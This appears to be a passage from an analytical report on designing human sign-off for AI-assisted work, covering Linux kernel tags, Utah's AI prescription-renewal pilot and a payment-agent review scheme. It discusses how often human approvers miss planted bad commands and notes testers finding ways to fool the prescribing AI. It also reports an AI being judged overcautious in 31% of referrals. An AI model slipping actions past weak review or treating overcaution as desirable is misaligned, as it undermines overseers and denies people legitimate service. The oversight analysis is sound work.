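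However, people don't always follow the AI's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of cases in which the defendant had not responded, as in many of the foreclosures that GMAC won. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its incorrect recommendations, though they relied on some, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. They were checking specific requirements, which is closer to looking up a citation than to deciding whether a whole document seems right.

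A signer may also have little reason to read when the loss is remote or insured. Louis Berger probably thought the Miami bridge so unlikely to collapse that saving a few weeks of work mattered more than the potential losses. Insurance reduces the signer's share of the loss. If the signer in the first example has a policy that covers all but the first $5,000, a careful read is worth 30 cents to them instead of $3. The insurer could restore some of the incentive by charging careless signers more or requiring certain checks, but, like an employer, it has difficulty finding out who reads.

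Finally, a company may want the signature but not the review. At GMAC, an employee who found errors would only have delayed the judgment. In such a job, careful reading takes time and can also annoy the employer. AI can make this kind of signing more attractive. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a mathematical model of academic peer review, predicts that once AI can write a passable report, some people who used to decline review requests will accept them and let the AI do the work. The journal then has more reviewers but less effort per review. Companies that need signatures could likewise find signers willing to take on work they would once have turned down because they had no time to read it.

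These conditions also explain why partial remedies often fall short. More time would not have shown Ochoa the missing symptom, and Stephan would not have had time to open better loan files.

### The case for a named signer anyway

A signature can still be useful even if nobody read the work, because it can identify a person or company for someone harmed by a mistake to pursue. Brandon Brownfield's family, for example, obtained a settlement from Louis Berger although the firm's review had missed the fatal joint. A signature can also add a defendant who has insurance, which helps the victim even if being insured makes the signer less careful. When the signer is an employee, the name is mainly useful to the victim's lawyer for identifying whom to question.

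The other argument is that liability can make the institution careful even if the individual signer isn't. Reading 300 items a day carefully would take 30 hours, or about four full-time reviewers. They would cost $1,800 a day in total and prevent $18,000 of expected harm, so a company should hire them once it expects to pay for more than 10% of that harm. It could also improve the work before it reaches a reviewer, which an individual signer usually can't do. There is some evidence that institutions respond this way. LoDuca's firm bought better access to legal databases after the invented cases came to light but before the judge had decided on sanctions. Butler Snow paid for an audit of hundreds of filings.

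The PCAOB made a similar argument for naming audit partners. It expected audit firms to choose partners more carefully if the public could see who had led each audit. But Deng, Kim and Ye use a mathematical model in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent* to show that the opposite could happen. If a partner's name is public, a successful audit also makes that partner more visible to other employers. The firm may therefore assign partners in a way that holds back their careers, even if this lowers audit quality.

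The argument about institutions is probably the best reason to keep a named signer whose review catches little. However, it works only if the company pays more when the review is bad. If courts accepted a signature as a complete defence, as Cigna has argued they should, the company in the example could employ one fast signer for $480 a day. Hiring enough people to read everything would cost another $1,320 a day and save nothing in damages.

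## Which designs suit each purpose

A company that wants a named signer and an effective review has to decide whether the same person should sign and review. The table compares the main cases so far.

| Sign-off | Declared purpose | What it certifies | Time per item | Evidence seen | Power to refuse | Who bore the loss | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal (Hyatt Regency) | Both | Responsibility for the whole engineering project | Unrecorded | Full plans | Yes | Victims; the engineers and their firm lost their certificates | None |
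| Co-signed chart (Ochoa) | Supervision, records or billing | Agreement with the diagnosis | Unrecorded | The assistant's chart | Too late to matter | Undecided | None |
| Lawyer's signature (*Mata*) | Both | Reasonable inquiry | Ample | The brief, with case law a search away | Yes | Two lawyers and their firm | None |
| Cigna denial | A doctor's judgment | Care not medically necessary | At most 9.5 seconds | Billing codes | In theory | Patients; lawsuit pending | None |
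| Foreclosure affidavit (GMAC) | Evidence for a court | Personal knowledge of the debt | At most 72 seconds | Little or none | Little | Homeowners; banks, by settlement | None |
| Bridge peer review (Miami) | Catching errors | Independent verification of the plans | Seven weeks for one bridge | Full plans, joints unchecked | Yes | Victims; firms, by settlement | None |
| Cervical smear reading | Catching errors | No abnormality found | 4.8 minutes at the legal cap | The slide itself | Yes | Patients with missed lesions | 58–83% in an experiment |
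| Claude Code prompt | Catching errors | One command may run | Unrecorded | One command | Yes | Nobody, in a test | 13.6% |

Researchers could measure the last two catch rates because they had chosen the items and knew which were bad. The other organisations relied on signatures for years without a comparable measurement.

Most of these signers could have refused. Gillum, LoDuca, Louis Berger's engineer and the Claude Code testers had that power, but it did little good because they hadn't noticed anything to refuse. A company gives up very little by granting a veto, which may be why so many approval schemes offer little else.

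The cases differ most in how much time the signers had. Stephan and Cigna's directors did not have time to review what they signed, so only a smaller workload would have helped. LoDuca and the Hyatt engineers had time for the decisive check but didn't do it, so capping their workload would have made no difference.

Who bore the losses had little to do with who had checked the work. Companies paid where they had organised bulk signing, licensed professionals paid where they controlled the work, and victims often bore the rest.

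### Two tags in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, uses separate lines for catching errors and holding liability. Each proposed change, called a patch, ends with tags naming people who wrote, handled or reviewed it.

The "Signed-off-by" tag dates from 2004. A year earlier, the software company SCO had sued IBM, claiming that IBM had put code from the older Unix system into Linux. Linux had no consistent record of where its contributions came from, so Linus Torvalds, its creator, asked contributors to certify a short text, the Developer Certificate of Origin, which covers their right to submit code but not whether the code works. By adding the tag, a contributor certifies one of three things: that they wrote the patch and have the right to submit it under its open-source licence, that they based it on earlier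 work whose licence allows this, or that they are passing on, unchanged, a patch that somebody else has certified. They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution.

"Reviewed-by", which the project added a few years later, covers the code's quality. The reviewer states that they carried out a technical review, raised any concerns with the submitter and were satisfied with the response. They also state that the patch is worthwhile and free of known problems that should keep it out. They do not guarantee that the patch will work, so someone who reviews it properly but misses a bug has not broken a promise.

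Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation, AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, add their own tag and take full responsibility for the contribution. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to the project's 2025 Maintainers Summit, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus and promised to draft one, but didn't commit to enforcing it. The policy shipped with Linux 7.0.

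Under the AI rule, "Signed-off-by" on an AI-written patch now implies that the submitter has reviewed the code as well as having the right to submit it. This is sensible, because otherwise the code might reach the maintainers without any human having read it. But the tag looks the same whether or not the submitter reviewed the code, so a separate reviewer is still valuable.

The same document requires an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix and disclose anything it couldn't test. The assistant may not send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

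Linux can be lenient with its reviewers partly because the kernel's licence disclaims warranties. A hospital or bank can't disclaim liability as easily. The tags also don't show how many bugs reviewers catch. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tried to find out by sending the project deliberately flawed patches without telling the maintainers, who banned the university's contributions in 2021. Anyone who plants errors to test reviewers needs the organisation's permission, even if individual reviewers don't know which items are tests.

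### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying a similar separation in medicine. Since January 2026, a pilot has let residents renew existing prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. The system also checks a national prescription database. It then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

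The agreement, which the parties signed in October 2025, appears as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
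| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The company's founders described a larger first phase, in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category (Fortune, 2026). The agreement's drug list has at least nine categories, so that would mean at least 2,250 renewals. The signed text requires only 250 patients in total. If most of them take blood-pressure pills, doctors would learn little about renewals of blood thinners.

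Even for common drugs, 250 patients is a small test. If physicians found no wrong decisions among them and missed none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean about 1,200 errors.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

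The second review could only make the AI look better. Nobody gave the 91% of cases that the first physician had approved to a second physician, who might have questioned some of them. The 97% is therefore better read as the share of renewals that at least one physician accepted than as a measure of accuracy. (Doctronic has also cited 99.2% agreement with clinicians, but its proposal shows that this figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not from renewals.)

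The agreement rates also can't show how many dangerous renewals physicians catch, because the physicians judged the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record might add: kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure trends, hospital discharge notes and diagnoses the patient didn't mention. A physician who works only from the AI's account is in much the same position as Ochoa with the assistant's chart. The office recommends encouraging patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, but not requiring it, partly because many ordinary renewals happen without a full record. It concedes that this comparison is imperfect, since such records matter most in long-term illness.

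The reviewers weren't independent either, because the early data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review. A physician who works for the company may feel some pressure to agree if disagreement delays its expansion. That pressure could be stronger in another Utah pilot, with Legion Health, because it has explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. It would pass the first test with four disagreements and fail with five. If physicians disagreed with an AI 3% of the time, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing that test. Doctronic's 91% agreement would fail, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

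### Who answers for the AI's prescriptions

Utah has put most of the liability on Doctronic. The agreement preserves any legal remedy an injured patient has against the company. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "Whether it's caused by the AI or not - we will take the risk." The agreement doesn't specifically require insurance, but Fortune reported that Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering the AI.

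Doctronic's terms of service were less generous. According to the state's May 2026 memo, they said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might not have enforced those terms, but they could have discouraged patients from suing or given the company a defence. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals in the pilot from the cap. Slides by Boyd, who directs the Office, list liability among the policy areas that stakeholders asked it to examine.

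Drug Topics (2026) reported that in the later phases, a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone. Listing a physician who doesn't review the renewal won't catch errors. The state has agreed not to discipline a provider whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, though Doctronic reportedly accepts that its physicians can be liable along with the company. If the company does pay for the AI's mistakes, this arrangement seems fairer than making physicians answer to a licensing board for prescriptions they never saw. Listing the company as the responsible party would be clearer.

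The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension of the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That argument supports phase one but doesn't justify moving to phase three. In June the American College of Physicians opposed letting AI approve renewals "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability", which would rule out the later phases.

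The board's chair, Alan Smith, had a more specific concern about blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," Smith told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* The state's May memo proposed removing drugs for irregular heartbeats from the list. For blood thinners, it proposed asking about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting drugs, and sending the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days. These rules would direct physicians' time to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, and would remain useful after physicians stop reviewing every renewal.

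Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The state had reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to fool the system might exploit. In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that these too could eventually run without human review.

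### Designing a review to catch errors

Amazon chose a much simpler rule after a series of outages, according to a March 2026 report in the Financial Times. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes they had made with AI. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the outages, saying that only one involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, the rule would have applied to at most one of them.

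A senior engineer has the competence and authority to review changes, but could quickly run out of time. If one senior engineer supports six colleagues who each make five AI-assisted changes a day, reviewing each change for 15 minutes would take seven and a half hours, leaving almost no time for other work. The engineer would probably start to skim. It would make more sense to send the engineer only the four or five changes a day that could do the most damage, whoever or whatever wrote them.

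Gaube and colleagues write that catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, whether the overseer can recognise it, and whether the available intervention works. Whether an error is detectable often depends on having evidence that didn't come from whoever did the work. For example, a reviewer who suspects that a supplier's bank details are wrong should phone a number from the original contract, because the number on the invoice may be wrong too.

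A machine should do any check that can be stated as a rule, such as whether a cited case exists or an invoice has already been paid. It should also do checks that are harder to state as rules if testing shows that it does them better than people, as with the planted commands in Claude Code. People's time is better spent on questions that depend on context or on what somebody meant.

The reviewer's workload needs a limit, and the organisation should decide in advance what happens to items beyond it. It is usually safest to make them wait. If they go through automatically after an hour, the limit protects the reviewer from overload but doesn't protect other people from the agent's unchecked errors.

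The organisation should then plant errors to test whether the review works, and some sound items that look suspicious to measure false alarms. It shouldn't punish reviewers for individual mistaken refusals, or they will learn to approve doubtful items. Utah's AI office took a similar view of caution in its AI prescribing pilot. Physicians judged that the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them, and the Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Unnecessary refusals are still undesirable, but the organisation can reduce them by improving its instructions.

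Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system. Utah's third phase would be mainly systemic because it checks a sample after the fact. Like the 5% chart reviews in Indiana, it would miss most isolated errors but could reveal that the AI repeatedly mishandles a particular drug.

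### Designing a signature to hold liability

Liability should usually rest with whoever controls the volume of work, the staffing and the choice of agent, and can pay if something goes wrong. This is normally the firm. An employee who clicks "approve" controls none of these and can rarely afford to pay. If the law or a contract requires a named person, it should be the manager who sets the workload, and that manager should sign for the process instead of for every item.

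The firm should state in writing what a signature covers. Linux contributors can see that "Signed-off-by" covers the right to submit code. Louis Berger's certification of a bridge, however, didn't make clear whether anyone had checked the joints. The statement should identify the agent and its version, the actions it may take, the checks that apply to each kind of action, and anything the signature doesn't cover. The firm also has to keep records of what the agent did and what each reviewer saw, or an injured person may struggle to prove what happened.

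Insurance makes payment to victims more certain, and a deductible, which makes the firm pay part of each loss, preserves some of its incentive to be careful. The insurer can also tie the premium to the planted-error results. None of this helps victims if the firm disclaims liability in its terms of service, as Doctronic tried to do.

### Where the designs conflict

Liability has to cover every action, since any of them might hurt someone, but a reviewer looking for errors should see only a few. Asking the reviewer to sign everything to complete the legal record would use up the attention that the important items need. A firm can avoid this by accepting liability for all actions in one document and requiring individual approval only for the dangerous ones.

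The conflict over blame is harder to resolve. By the incentive formula, a signer with nothing at stake may skim, but a reviewer who could lose their job over a missed error has reason to hide close calls. A reasonable compromise is to hold reviewers accountable for doing the agreed check and for how well they catch planted errors, and to have the firm pay any damages. Reviewers who approve items without opening the evidence should still face consequences.

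Testing reviewers can also create legal risk. If a firm's tests show that its reviewers miss 40% of planted errors, a victim's lawyer may argue that the firm knew its review was weak. Some firms will therefore be tempted not to test. Courts and regulators could reduce that temptation by treating regular testing, followed by improvements, as evidence of care, and a failure to test as evidence against the firm.

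The two purposes also differ in how independent the signer should be. Catching errors favors an outsider, who is less likely to share the author's assumptions, but liability should rest with the party in control. Paying an outsider to review the work is therefore not a good reason to transfer all the liability to them.

One person can still do both jobs when there are few items and that person has the time, evidence and authority to decide, as Bird did with the architect's plans. A small business owner who personally approves three large payments a week can also do both, because the owner knows the suppliers, can phone them, and will lose money if a payment is wrong. The same owner would need help to approve 300 payments a day.

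### An agent that proposes 300 payments a day

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to prepare supplier payments on 20 working days a month. All the figures below are invented, but the company could replace most of them with its own after a few months. A separate program first checks every payment for duplicates, mismatched invoices and changed bank details. The company then sends payments down one of three routes:

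| Route | Payments a day | Wrong per month | Left after machine check | Left after human review | Average loss | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review: under $1,000, known supplier, everything matches | 260 | 26 | 2.6 | 2.6 | $300 | $780 |
| Short review: $1,000 to $20,000, or a minor mismatch | 30 | 12 | 3 | 1.2 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Full review: over $20,000, a new payee or changed bank details | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | $40,000 | $24,000 |
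| Total | 300 | 44 | 8.6 | 4.4 | | $30,780 |

The example assumes that the program stops 90%, 75% and 50% of the errors on the three routes. It does worst on the last route because a convincing fraud may match all the paperwork. The reviewer then catches 60% of the remaining errors in a short review and 80% in a full one.

A short review takes three minutes. A full review takes 15 and includes a call to the supplier on a number from the company's own records. The daily work adds up as follows:

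- 30 short reviews: 90 minutes
- 10 full reviews: 150 minutes
- about five payments held by the program, three of them false alarms: 25 minutes
- one planted error on each reviewed route, on average: 18 minutes

The review takes 283 minutes a day, or about 4.7 hours, so one person can do it and still have other duties. At $60 an hour, it costs $5,660 a month. Without it, the expected loss would be $135,780, so the reviewer saves $105,000. Reviewing the other 260 payments for three minutes each would take 13 more hours a day and save at most $780 a month.

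The reviewer works for at most five hours, and any remaining payments wait until the next day. The payment system blocks planted errors even if the reviewer approves them. Because only about three real errors a month reach each reviewed route, most of the bad payments the reviewer sees are planted. This should help the reviewer stay alert, but the measured catch rate may not hold if the planting stops.

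One month gives only a rough estimate of the reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors on the full-review route, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. After three months at the same rate, the interval narrows to about 68% to 88%.

The company is liable for all 300 payments. If money goes to the wrong account, it normally still owes its supplier. The finance director signs a monthly statement listing the routes, the dollar limits, the reviewer's hours and the planted-error results, and answers to the board for them. The reviewer pays no damages and can refuse any payment without a manager's permission. Skipping the phone call on a full review is a disciplinary matter, even if the payment turns out to be fine.

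An insurance policy pays the part of any loss above $25,000. If every error on the full-review route costs exactly $40,000, the company's own expected loss falls to $21,780 a month with the reviewer and $90,780 without, so the company still has a strong financial reason to employ the reviewer. It also needs cash for bad months, since there is about a 12% chance that two or more of these errors will get through in the same month.

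If the reviewer finds only three of the first 20 planted errors on the full-review route, the expected monthly loss there rises from $24,000 to about $102,000. The company should then stop relying on the review as it stands. It could hold those payments for a day, have a second person make the phone calls without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and plant another 20 errors to check whether the change worked.
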